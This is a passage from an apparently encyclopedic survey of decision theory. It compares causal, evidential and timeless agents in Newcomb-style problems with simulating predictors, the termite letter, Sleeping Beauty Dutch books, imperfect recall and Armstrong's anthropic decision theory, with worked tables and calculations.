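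In all these cases, the predictor learns what the agent would do only from somebody in her exact situation. That person exists before anything that depends on the choice has happened, so observing the situation doesn't reveal how those things turned out. So for an agent who uses the minimal class, the best act is also part of the ex ante optimal policy, the plan with the highest expected utility as judged before anything in the problem has happened. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* states that, for this match, the people in her exact situation must also be the same people as those who act as she does, and she must care about their payoffs as much as her own.

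Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, says that a simulation makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless", because she reasons without yet knowing her position in the problem. He adds that the predictor must keep her ignorant for the simulation to serve its purpose. If a simulated player knew she was simulated, she could take one box so that the real box would be filled, and the real player, knowing she was real, could take both.

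### The termite letter

How an agent updates on her own existence doesn't affect her choice with the transparent boxes, but it does in the case of the homeowner and the termites. The homeowner's house has a 1% chance of an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the house has termites and whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes if and only if the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. Many writers call this "XOR blackmail", after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky objects to the name in *termite dilemma* because people don't normally call this blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to.

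An evidential owner who is sure that she is real pays once the letter has arrived, as before. The effect of paying is easier to see in a population of 10,000 such houses:

| | All owners would refuse | All owners would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters | 100, all to houses with termites | 9,900, all to houses without |
| Damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Payments to the predictor | $0 | $9,900,000 |
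| Average loss per owner | $10,000 | $10,990 |

A policy of paying changes which houses get letters but not how many are infested, so the ex ante optimal policy is to refuse. A timeless agent also refuses if her diagram has no arrow from her computation to the termites, because she then compares the two averages in the bottom row.

Suppose the predictor predicts what the owner would do by simulating her as she opens the letter. He has to do this for every house before he knows whether to send a letter. Someone holding the letter may therefore be simulated, and what she does is evidence about who else is holding one.

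| | I refuse | I pay |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (1%) | Both the simulated and the real owner have a letter; loss $1,000,000 | Only the simulated owner has a letter; loss $1,000,000 |
| No termites (99%) | Only the simulated owner has a letter; no loss | Both have a letter; loss $1,000 |

Take first an owner who cares about the real owner's losses and uses the minimal reference class. Every box in the table contains somebody with a letter, so the letter tells her nothing about termites:

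Loss if I refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Loss if I pay: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990

She refuses. But the self-indication assumption multiplies the probability of each box by the number of letter-holders in it. If she refuses, termites have a weight of 0.01 × 2 and no termites a weight of 0.99, so the chance of termites is 0.02/1.01, or 1.98%. If she pays, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99 × 2, and the chance is 0.01/1.99, or 0.50%:

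Loss if I refuse: 0.0198 × 1,000,000 = about $19,800

Loss if I pay: 0.00503 × 1,000,000 + 0.99497 × 1,000 = about $6,020

She pays, just as she would without the simulation. She would pay up to about $14,850, although the infestation costs the average owner only $10,000. A self-sampling rule with a wider reference class gives the same figures if the class consists of the simulated owner and the real one, whether or not they hold letters, because every box then has two members and only the number holding letters varies.

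The bad result also returns if the owner is selfish. If her simulated counterpart has no house and doesn't care about anyone else's, the letter matters to her only if she is real. With the minimal class, if she refuses, the chance that she is real and has termites is 0.01 × 0.5. If she pays, the chance that she is real and loses $1,000 is 0.99 × 0.5.

| What the owner values | Updating rule | Loss if she refuses | Loss if she pays | Choice |
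|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real owner's money | Minimal class | $10,000 | $10,990 | Refuse |
| The real owner's money | Self-indication | $19,802 | $6,020 | Pay |
| Her own money | Minimal class | $5,000 | $495 | Pay |
| Her own money | Self-indication | $9,901 | $497 | Pay |

The reasoning can fairly be called "more updateless", but it isn't always updateless enough. An evidential owner who may be a simulation refuses to pay only if she also uses one particular updating rule and cares about the real owner. A causal owner refuses without any of this, because paying can't get rid of termites. The termite letter is therefore better evidence for TDT over EDT than the transparent boxes are, at least if the predictor simulates the people he writes to.

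### The computation and its instances

The timeless agent and the evidential agent who may be a simulation often choose alike, but they think of themselves differently. The timeless agent identifies herself with a computation that has the same output in the predictor's forecast as in front of the real boxes, so she doesn't need to ask which run is hers. The evidential agent thinks she is one of the runs, doesn't know which, and treats her act as evidence about the others. *Functional Decision Theory* comes close to the evidential agent's view when it describes the agent as having a "twin" in the predictor's mind, although a functional agent doesn't wonder whether she is the twin.

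Cooper and colleagues contrast two ways for a causal theorist to defend one-boxing. On the simulation account, an agent can influence either the prediction or the real choice, depending on whether she is the simulation or the real person, whereas on accounts like Yudkowsky's she influences both at once.

The difference affects what each agent does when she sees a million in a transparent box:

| How the predictor works | Timeless agent | Evidential agent |
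|---|---|---|
| Runs a simulation that she can't tell from herself | One box | One box |
| Runs a simulation, but she can tell that she is real | One box | Both boxes |
| Works out her choice without simulating her | One box | Both boxes |

An evidential agent can doubt that the million is real only if someone else has the same evidence as she does. A timeless agent needs only a forecast that depends on her computation. Yudkowsky thought a forecast could depend on it even if the predictor took shortcuts.

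How much this matters depends on whether good prediction requires simulation. Neal puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it doesn't, and asks for a hint of another method that avoids backward causation. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to foresee which boxes you take, so she might need to reproduce only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could base your choice on any memory or feeling, so a predictor who can foresee the choice must be able to foresee the rest. The reader then pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a player knew and accepted it.

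The reader seems to be right about most predictors. Aaronson's reply holds for a player who decides by counting letters, but few people would do that with a million dollars at stake. Newcomb's problem also doesn't require near-perfect accuracy, since an evidential agent takes only the opaque box even if the predictor barely beats a coin toss. A predictor could surely do that well by looking at what similar people did, or by using a questionnaire, which doesn't simulate anybody seeing a million dollars.

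Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even when the predictor doesn't simulate her. On this view, whether you should think you might be some entity depends only on how it behaves, so you should treat anything sure to act as you do as if it were an exact copy of you. The evidential agent can then be unsure whether she is the prediction, but she has to decide which processes behave enough like her to count as possible selves. This is very close to the timeless agent's problem of deciding which processes run her computation.

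An imperfect simulation needn't change the evidential agent's choice, provided that she can't tell who she is. Suppose that the simulated and the real agent would respond to the sight of a million in the same way only 90% of the time:

| Simulated agent would take | Real agent would take | Probability | Real player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 45% | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Both | 45% | $1,000 |
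| One box | Both | 5% | $1,001,000 |
| Both | One box | 5% | $1,000 |

Somebody who sees a million and takes both is the simulation in the second and fourth rows. In the third row, two people see a million, and only the real one takes both, so with the minimal class this row counts for 2.5% instead of 5%:

V(both) = (0.50 × 1,000 + 0.025 × 1,001,000) / 0.525 = about $48,600

Taking one box is worth about $1,000,000, so she still takes one.

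The source of the errors matters more. Neal imagines an accurate simulation whose results a careless assistant sometimes mixes up. These errors have nothing to do with the player, so she can't expect to benefit from them. But if the simulation goes wrong whenever a player thinks of a certain argument, a player who has just thought of it can no longer rely on the predictor's record.

The predictor could also run a single simulation and use it to fill boxes for a million identical players. Each player would then have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being the simulation, far below the causal agent's threshold of 1 in 1,001. A causal agent who cares about all the players' money still takes one box, because the simulation's choice determines what goes in a million boxes. With transparent boxes, an evidential agent also takes one box. However unlikely it was beforehand that she was the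 simulation, seeing a full box and taking both would prove it, since all the real boxes would then be empty.

The evidential agent's choices also depend on whom she cares about, as the termite letter showed. In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, agents likewise decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. He presents it as a practical proposal that brings certain gains, without claiming that it is the ideal way to decide.

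### Repairing causal decision theory

Doubt about who she is can make a causal agent take one box. Cooper and colleagues investigate whether the right doubts could make her choose well in every problem of this kind. They begin with a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills box B at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The predictor is therefore right 75% of the time.

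The agent is now in a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. She makes one choice after heads and two after tails. If she answers as Elga did ("thirding"), she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and thinks she has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. If she answers as Lewis did ("halfing"), the chance is 1/4. Both are high enough for a causal agent to take one box. But suppose box A holds more than $1,000. The largest amount for which each agent still takes one box is:

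| Agent | Takes one box if box A holds less than |
|---|---|
| Follows the ex ante optimal policy | $500,000 |
| Causal, halfing | $333,333 |
| Causal, thirding | $500,000 |
| Evidential, halfing | $500,000 |
| Evidential, thirding | $666,667 |

If box A holds $400,000, for example, the expected value in advance is $750,000 for taking one box and $650,000 for taking both. A causal agent who halves thinks taking one box has a 1/4 chance of gaining her $1,000,000 and a 3/4 chance of losing her $400,000, so she wrongly takes both. Causal agents must third to match the best plan, while evidential agents must halve. The termite letter follows the same pattern, since the evidential owner pays if she thirds but not if she halves.

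Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved in 1997 that if everything that depends on an agent's choice does so through exact copies of her, then every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal agent who thirds. Here, a policy assigns a probability to each act, and it is ratifiable if a causal agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in choosing differently this once.

The reason is that thirding counts opportunities in the right proportions. With the 75% predictor and $1,000 in box A, a causal agent who thirds values taking one box at about $332,667 more than taking two. An agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, or 1.5 times on average. Multiplying the two figures gives $499,000, which is exactly the advantage, calculated in advance, of being a one-boxer.

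Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where other parts of the world respond to the agent without copying her. They call these parts "dependants", and describe each one by a dependence function, which gives the dependant's probabilities for each act in terms of the agent's. What can be proved depends on the function's shape:

| Dependence function | How the agent models a dependant | What follows |
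|---|---|---|
| A polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | It runs a fixed number of simulations of her and responds to what they do | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable |
| Continuous, so that it never jumps | It runs more and more simulations, in a series of ever better approximations | Some series of ratifiable policies approaches the optimal ones |
| Differentiable, so that it has a definite rate of change everywhere | It runs simulations that match the effect of small changes in her policy | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable |

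The condition in the first row is both necessary and sufficient for an exact model made of simulations, and the condition in the third row is both necessary and sufficient for a model of small changes. For differentiable functions, the paper also offers "generalised generalised thirding", a method defined without reference to simulations. It weights the agent's probability of being in a dependant's position according to how strongly the dependant responds to her.

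Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, taking a drug in between that makes her forget the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

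Written in terms of p and 1 − p, this formula has no negative coefficients: (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³. It is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two wakings, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. A Dorothea who thirds therefore thinks the chance that she is herself is only 1/7. Three policies are then ratifiable:

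| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third is the best policy available and the second is the worst. The theorems guarantee only that the best policy is among those a causal agent could settle on, so she might settle on a worse one. An agent who chose the policy with the highest expected utility in advance would not have this problem.

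Cooper and colleagues show that the results also need two assumptions. First, the dependence function must be continuous. It wouldn't be if, for example, a predictor filled box B only for players whose probability of taking one box was exactly 1. For some discontinuous functions, no reasonable account of self-locating belief always makes the best policy ratifiable for a causal agent. Second, dependants who randomise must do so independently each time. For instance, once Theodora's probabilities are fixed, her first choice mustn't be correlated with her second.

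There are also reasons to doubt that CDT was only missing uncertainty about identity. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, both players may be unsure which of the two they are, yet each cares only about her own payoff. Defecting raises that payoff by a point whichever player she is, so two causal agents still defect and do badly. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent has the same goal wherever she might be. For example, a Dorothea who suspects that she is part of Theodora's reasoning must still want the real Dorothea to get a short prison sentence.

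The case for cooperating also holds when the players know who they are. Suppose one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one, and the hats hardly affect how they think. Each knows which copy she is, so a causal agent can't cite uncertainty about her identity as a reason to cooperate. But their choices are still closely linked, and mutual cooperation is still better for both than mutual defection. An evidential agent and a timeless agent each cooperate for the same reason as before.

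The simulation story also doesn't seem to explain why people find one-boxing attractive. Suppose you play many practice rounds of Newcomb's problem with toy money. You try reaching for one box and grabbing the second at the last moment, and you try deciding by elaborate rules. Box B is full every time you take it alone and empty every time you take both. If you then played for real money, you would probably take one box because of what you had seen, without considering whether you were simulated. A causal theorist can reply that a good argument for an act needn't be what first makes it attractive. But someone who would take one box whether or not the predictor used a simulation can't give the simulation as her reason.

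The probabilities that the repair requires also depend, oddly, on the method used. In a second version of the twins' dilemma, a drug sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, and Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion is √(0.8p + 0.1). The best policy is always to cooperate. One of the paper's methods makes this policy ratifiable by giving Dorothea a 1/3 chance of being herself, and another does so by giving her a 1/6 chance. Cooper and colleagues openly say that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. But Dorothea knows which twin she is, so it is hard to regard either number as a measure of her uncertainty about it.

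## Betting inconsistencies and the choice of updating rule, 2009 to 2026

In the simulation cases, a causal agent must be a thirder to match the best plan, while an evidential agent must be a halfer. The same holds in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, which involves no prediction. This is awkward for an evidential agent who agrees with Elga that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes.

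### Counting the wakings twice

Suppose each time Beauty wakes, somebody offers her a bet that wins her $20 if the coin landed heads and loses her $10 if it landed tails. She learns the result only when the experiment is over, and she cares about her total winnings. If she accepts every time, she wins $20 after heads and loses $10 twice after tails. On Sunday, the expected value of this plan is 0.5 × $20 − 0.5 × $20 = $0.

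When she wakes, the bet's value to her depends on both her probability for heads and her decision theory:

| | Heads has probability 1/2 | Heads has probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $0 | −$6.67 |
| CDT | $5 | $0 |

A causal Beauty counts only the bet in front of her, so she stands to lose $10 after tails. An evidential Beauty treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts on the other day too, so she stands to lose $20. If she also thirds, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails brings two wakings:

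V(accept) = 1/3 × 20 − 2/3 × 20 = −6.67

An evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, once through her beliefs and once through her correlated acts. She would therefore want a prize of $40 on heads before risking $10 at each waking, the same odds an ordinary bettor would ask if she gave heads a probability of 1/5. The gap between the prize that is fair in advance and the prize she demands grows with the number of wakings. If tails led to 1,000 wakings, a prize of $10,000 would make the bet fair in advance, but she would demand $10 million.

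The double counting depends on her caring about both wakings. If she cared only about her winnings from the present waking, an evidential thirder would value the bet at zero and an evidential halfer at $5.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that an evidential halfer and a causal thirder generally make the same choices, so nobody could work out Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from her bets alone.

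### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together are sure to lose her money. Many philosophers treat vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004. Briggs found another against evidential thirders in 2010, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates it.

| | Hitchcock: heads | Hitchcock: tails | Briggs: heads | Briggs: tails |
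|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | 15 | 15 | −15 |
| Bet at each waking | 10 | −10 | −20 | 5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Sunday's bets are fair, and a few cents added to each bet would make an indifferent agent accept. The waking bets have these values:

| Agent | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, halfing | 0 | −7.50 |
| Causal, thirding | −3.33 | −3.33 |
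| Evidential, halfing | −5 | −5 |
| Evidential, thirding | −10 | 0 |

Only the causal halfer takes Hitchcock's bets, and only the evidential thirder takes Briggs's.

The bookmaker must not exploit anything Beauty doesn't know. Conitzer gives an example in which a thirder would lose on a pair of bets if the bookmaker offered the second only on Monday. But if she knew his plan, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse. The bets in the table avoid this problem because the bookmaker can take the same drug and wake on the same schedule as Beauty.

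Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from all such books. Let P(w) be the probability of a world before anyone wakes, n the number of wakings in it, and x what one bet pays there. A causal thirder multiplies each world's probability by n, while an evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by n, so both accept the bet when Σ P(w) × n × x is above zero. An evidential thirder multiplies both the probability and the payoff by n, and so accepts when Σ P(w) × n² × x is above zero.

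Changing Beauty's betting goal doesn't remove the extra factor of n. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), she follows the Kelly criterion, which sizes bets to make wealth grow as fast as possible, and her betting strategy is the same before and during the experiment. For illustration, suppose she stakes a fraction of her wealth on tails at even odds at every waking. The best fraction, judged on Sunday, is 1/3. A causal thirder also chooses 1/3 when she wakes, but an evidential thirder with the same goal chooses 3/5.

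An evidentialist could be a halfer, who gives heads a credence of 1/2 on waking. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends this answer and attributes Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers to CDT, which lets Beauty suppose that her other waking self might choose anything. But on Lewis's version of halfing, Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust give a further Dutch book against this version that works whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory. To avoid it, an evidentialist halfer has to be a double halfer, whose credence in heads stays at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday.

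Double halfing also has an odd consequence. In a variant that Michael Titelbaum published in 2012, the researchers toss a coin on each day, but Tuesday's toss affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, she considers how likely it is that today's coin lands heads. If Monday's coin lands heads, today must be Monday, so today's coin lands heads. If Monday's coin lands tails, today is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday.

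Double halfer: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8

Thirder: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2

Expecting today's toss of a fair coin to favour heads is hard to justify. Pust has argued that this problem isn't specific to halfers. In *A double-halfer embarrassment*, Ackermans (2025) replies that thirders don't face it.

### A calculator that is right 99% of the time

Paul Christiano found a case of double counting that needs neither amnesia nor doubt about how many observers there are. An agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, then checks it on a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time. The calculator shows "true". Somebody then offers her a bet in which she wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. She should refuse, since a 99% chance of winning $1 doesn't justify a 1% chance of losing $1,000.

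Christiano also assumes that the universe is so large that many copies of the agent face the same choice, each with her own calculator, and that those who see "true" all choose alike. In this setup, the agent cares about their total winnings, treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, and updates on what she sees before calculating expected values.

If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and can win $1 each. If it is false, only 1% see "true" and can lose $1,000 each. Per copy, she values accepting at:

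0.99 × 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.88

She accepts the bet, and would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, odds that would suit somebody who was 99.99% sure. She has counted the calculator's reliability twice, once as evidence for the statement and again in the number of copies who bet. Before anyone used a calculator, the plan to accept had an expected value of 0.5 × 0.99 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about −$4.51 per copy.

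The total number of copies is the same whether or not the statement is true, so self-sampling with the wide reference class double counts, as self-indication does. With the minimal class, the agent doesn't double count, because some copy sees "true" either way and the statement keeps its probability of 50%. The numbers of copies alone then give odds of 99 to 1.

The result also depends on who can bet. Suppose the copies who see "false" can make the corresponding bet against the statement, and they accept whenever she does. Then 99% of the copies win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, whether or not the statement is true. Accepting costs an average of $9.01 per copy, so she refuses. Her correlation with copies who have seen something different corrects her choice here, but it causes the problem in a case of Conitzer's.

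### Rooms of different colours

Halfing protects an evidential Beauty only if her wakings are exactly alike. In Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", she finds a piece of paper in her room each time she wakes. A second fair coin determines whether it is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red paper, the minimal rule excludes one of the four equally likely worlds, the one in which the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper is blue, because it contains no red waking. This leaves heads with a probability of 1/3, even though the colour seems irrelevant to the first coin.

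The double halfer therefore has a thirder's probabilities as soon as she looks at the paper. If she would bet the same way on seeing blue, she values the $20 bet at −$6.67, like an evidential thirder. Real wakings nearly always differ in some detail like this, so the safe combination of EDT and halfing would rarely be available.

Some halfers deny that the paper should move Beauty's probability. Conitzer avoids that dispute with a variant in which she always wakes twice and halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey. Her gains and losses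 from accepting everything are:

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | No bet | 9 | 9 | No bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The first bet is worth 1 in advance, so everybody takes it. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She can rule out "black, grey". Each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white waking, so each has a probability of 1/3 on either view. If she is sure that she would choose alike in both rooms, the waking bet is worth:

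CDT: 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2

EDT: 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

The evidential Beauty accepts. By symmetry she also accepts in a black room, so she loses 2 whatever happens. In the white room, she counts the bets she would win in a black room, but she has ruled out the only sequence in which a black-room bet loses. In the black room, she makes the same mistake about white-room bets. Although the waking bet looks good in every room, always accepting it was worth −3 in advance.

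This assumes that, because her information is symmetric, what Beauty does in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable for an evidentialist to deny this. If you see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, you expect her to be kind to people on her right. We could imagine a brain scan showing that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to decide in rooms of different colours, in which case her choice in one would not be evidence about her choice in the other. But we could equally imagine a scan showing that colour makes no difference, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one such case.

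If m is the chance that Beauty would make the same choice in both rooms, accepting is worth 12m − 8 more than refusing. She therefore accepts when m is above two thirds, so the link between her choices doesn't have to be perfect.

The Dutch book also does not require memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with psychological twins who share a bank account. The researchers wake one twin alone with probability 1/4, the other alone with probability 1/4, and both in separate rooms with probability 1/2. Each twin who is offered the waking bet does the calculation above and accepts. Rational people who want different things can do badly as a group, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the twins want the same thing.

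Conitzer calls this a serious blow to EDT. He suggests that evidentialists might restrict the theory to correlations with things like a lesion or a predictor's forecast, though he isn't sure they could do so coherently. The restriction would also give up the case of the two duplicates with buttons, one of the better arguments for EDT. His Dutch book is harder to answer than Briggs's because the probabilities aren't in dispute, so Beauty can't avoid it by adopting a different view of the coin.

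### Imperfect recall

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if she forgets something she knew or did earlier. Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld have since studied what causal and evidential agents do in games with imperfect recall.

Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, warns against judging Beauty's beliefs by her bets, because an agent may act strangely for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. But in additive games, where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, a causal thirder always gets the highest expected total, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. He doesn't think this result necessarily settles what Beauty should believe. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved, and Cooper and colleagues restate, that in games generally a causal thirder can settle on a policy if and only if no small shift towards any one act would raise the policy's expected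 utility as judged in advance. This is why Dorothea, in the twins' dilemma, could settle on the worst policy as well as the best.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's well-known example of the absent-minded driver, a driver comes to two identical exits and can't remember at the second whether he has passed the first. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff before he sets out is 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3.

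A causal thirder who expects to follow this policy thinks he is at the first exit with probability 0.6, since he always reaches that one and reaches the second two thirds of the time. Leaving and driving on are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. An evidential thirder weights each possible journey by the number of exits he meets on it:

V(p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

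This is highest when p is about 0.53, which lowers his expected payoff, as calculated before the journey, to 1.28. He is too willing to leave because a journey that ends at the first exit contains only one decision and so gets half the weight of the others.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) instead pairs EDT with a general form of double halfing. It also specifies what an agent's choice is evidence for. An agent considering a change to her plan assumes that she would make the same change wherever she has exactly the same information and follow her original plan everywhere else.

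This definition blocks the Dutch book in Conitzer's coloured rooms. It assumes that accepting in the white room is no evidence that Beauty accepts in the black one, so she values the bet at −2 and refuses it. Conitzer thought she obviously had that evidence. The copies who wear red and blue hats in a prisoner's dilemma would also lose their reason to cooperate, since each can see which hat she is wearing.

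### Choosing without asking where you are

Christiano concluded that an evidential agent should calculate expected utility using the probabilities she started with, without updating first. She should work out what would happen if everyone like her responded in a given way to what she sees. On this view, "updating" describes something that happens within the calculation. The agent with the calculator then bets at 99%, and Beauty refuses the waking bet in the coloured rooms because she values accepting it at −3. This is the updateless version of EDT, which doesn't require a view about the probability of being in one place rather than another.

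In 2009, Wei Dai questioned whether probabilities about where you are fit into expected utility theory. Under the theory's independence axiom, if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise to one that yields B with probability p and C otherwise. This is plausible when A and C would happen in different possible worlds, since only one of those worlds is real. But if p is your probability of being in one place rather than another, what happens in both places is real, and each outcome can affect the value of the other.

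In Dai's example, somebody copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Exactly one vaccine works, you don't know which, and you want at least one of you to get it. If you consider only your own room, every button gives you a 50% chance of immunity. But you and your copy will press the same button, so A and B each give a 50% chance that at least one of you is immune, while C guarantees it.

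You can see why C is best only by evaluating what happens in both rooms together, and that evaluation doesn't use your probability of being the original. Dai concluded that such probabilities would have to get any meaning they have from an extended theory of decision. The example doesn't count against EDT, because an evidential agent who cares about both people takes her own choice as evidence of her copy's and so presses C.

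Armstrong develops a theory without these probabilities. Every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about total winnings, paying x each time is worth:

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x

She should therefore buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about average winnings per waking, the value is 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, and she should pay at most £1/2, as a halfer would. In both cases Armstrong uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 and assumes that an agent can commit her future selves to a plan.

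A variant with no Sunday has two possible people, Beauty and Snow White. After heads, the researchers create one of them at random, and after tails they create both. Armstrong argues that the missing Sunday shouldn't matter, because if Beauty had forgotten Sunday, she wouldn't pay to get the memory back before buying a coupon.

Selfishness is ambiguous here. If Beauty cares only about Beauty, and a world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her, she will pay up to £2/3. If she cares about whichever of them exists after heads, she will pay up to £1/2. To get these answers without a Sunday self, Armstrong needs the further principle that agents who face the same linked choices with the same payoffs should choose alike. He acknowledges that a causal theorist could reject this principle.

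Armstrong's theory also reinterprets the dispute over reference classes, because on his account choosing a reference class amounts to choosing whom to care about. If Beauty cares about average welfare in a population that includes k people outside the experiment, the most she should pay is £(2k + 2)/(3k + 4), which rises from £1/2 towards £2/3 as k grows. The same fraction is the probability of tails under the self-sampling rule when the reference class includes those k outsiders.

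To cover agents who aren't identical, he introduces "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. Suppose each Beauty has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at five pence more. Both can safely believe that they will choose alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than five pence above it. At prices in between, a Beauty who believed this would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she didn't, so the belief would be false. An agent who follows the theory accepts any self-confirming linking that the other agent will also accept, and then maximises expected utility.

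Armstrong describes this as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory. It avoids the double counting because it counts wakings only in the payoffs. But he still needs an agreed way to divide the gains when agents have different goals.

### Keeping the beliefs

Anthony DiGiovanni defends the evidential thirder in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she can see that Briggs's two bets lose money together, and she will commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she has to decide after waking, when she thinks that tails is more likely and that her choice is evidence about her bets at both awakenings if tails came up. Given those beliefs, the waking bet is a good one. In his view, the sure loss gives her no reason to change her beliefs, because it appears only from a perspective she doesn't have when she chooses. *Sleeping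 Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* had also argued, for halfers only, that being open to a Dutch book doesn't make Beauty irrational.

DiGiovanni's reply works better for the copies with calculators, who may never have had a chance to plan, than for Beauty, who could plan on Sunday. She would pay on Sunday to prevent herself from taking a bet she will want on Monday. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about causal agents who expect to meet a predictor, so if DiGiovanni's defence succeeds, a two-boxer can use it too.

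His other argument is stronger. Beauty's probability for heads is supposed to describe a coin, so it would be strange if she had to choose it to suit her decision theory. Someone undecided between CDT and EDT would, for that reason alone, have to be undecided about the coin. Beauty's probability would also have to depend on how much she cared about other people.

He illustrates this with ten people in separate cubicles who can't tell themselves apart by their memories. If a coin lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a deal that pays her $4 after heads and costs her $1 after tails (DiGiovanni doesn't set the size of the prize). Before the coin is tossed, always taking the deal has an expected value for each person of 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.30.

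| Evidential agent in a red jacket | Probability of heads | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about all ten, minimal class | 1/2 | −$3.00 |
| Cares only about herself, minimal class | 1/2 | $1.50 |
| Cares only about herself, self-indication | 1/11 | −$0.55 |

With the minimal class, the altruist bets correctly but the selfish agent does not. If beliefs were judged by the bets they lead to, the two would have to hold different beliefs about the coin because they value different things. DiGiovanni adds that even an altruist has trouble if the others' choices are only loosely linked to hers, because she then counts too few of the losses.

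One commenter objected that DiGiovanni's position allows for Beauty's second waking in both her beliefs and her payoffs, when it should be allowed for in only one of them. The commenter compared this to mixing purple paint, where you can add the red before or after the blue, but if you do both, the result isn't purple. DiGiovanni replied that the two steps have different purposes, because one is about what to believe and the other is about what to do.

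Another commenter observed that agents who can modify themselves will stop updating to avoid losses, so most future agents may not update, and argued that it would be odd if nearly everyone ignored a correct rule. DiGiovanni didn't find this odd, because those agents' predecessors would have bound them to a plan, and no predecessor had bound him. In a later essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), he objects more generally to using the verdict one wants to justify a way of making decisions.

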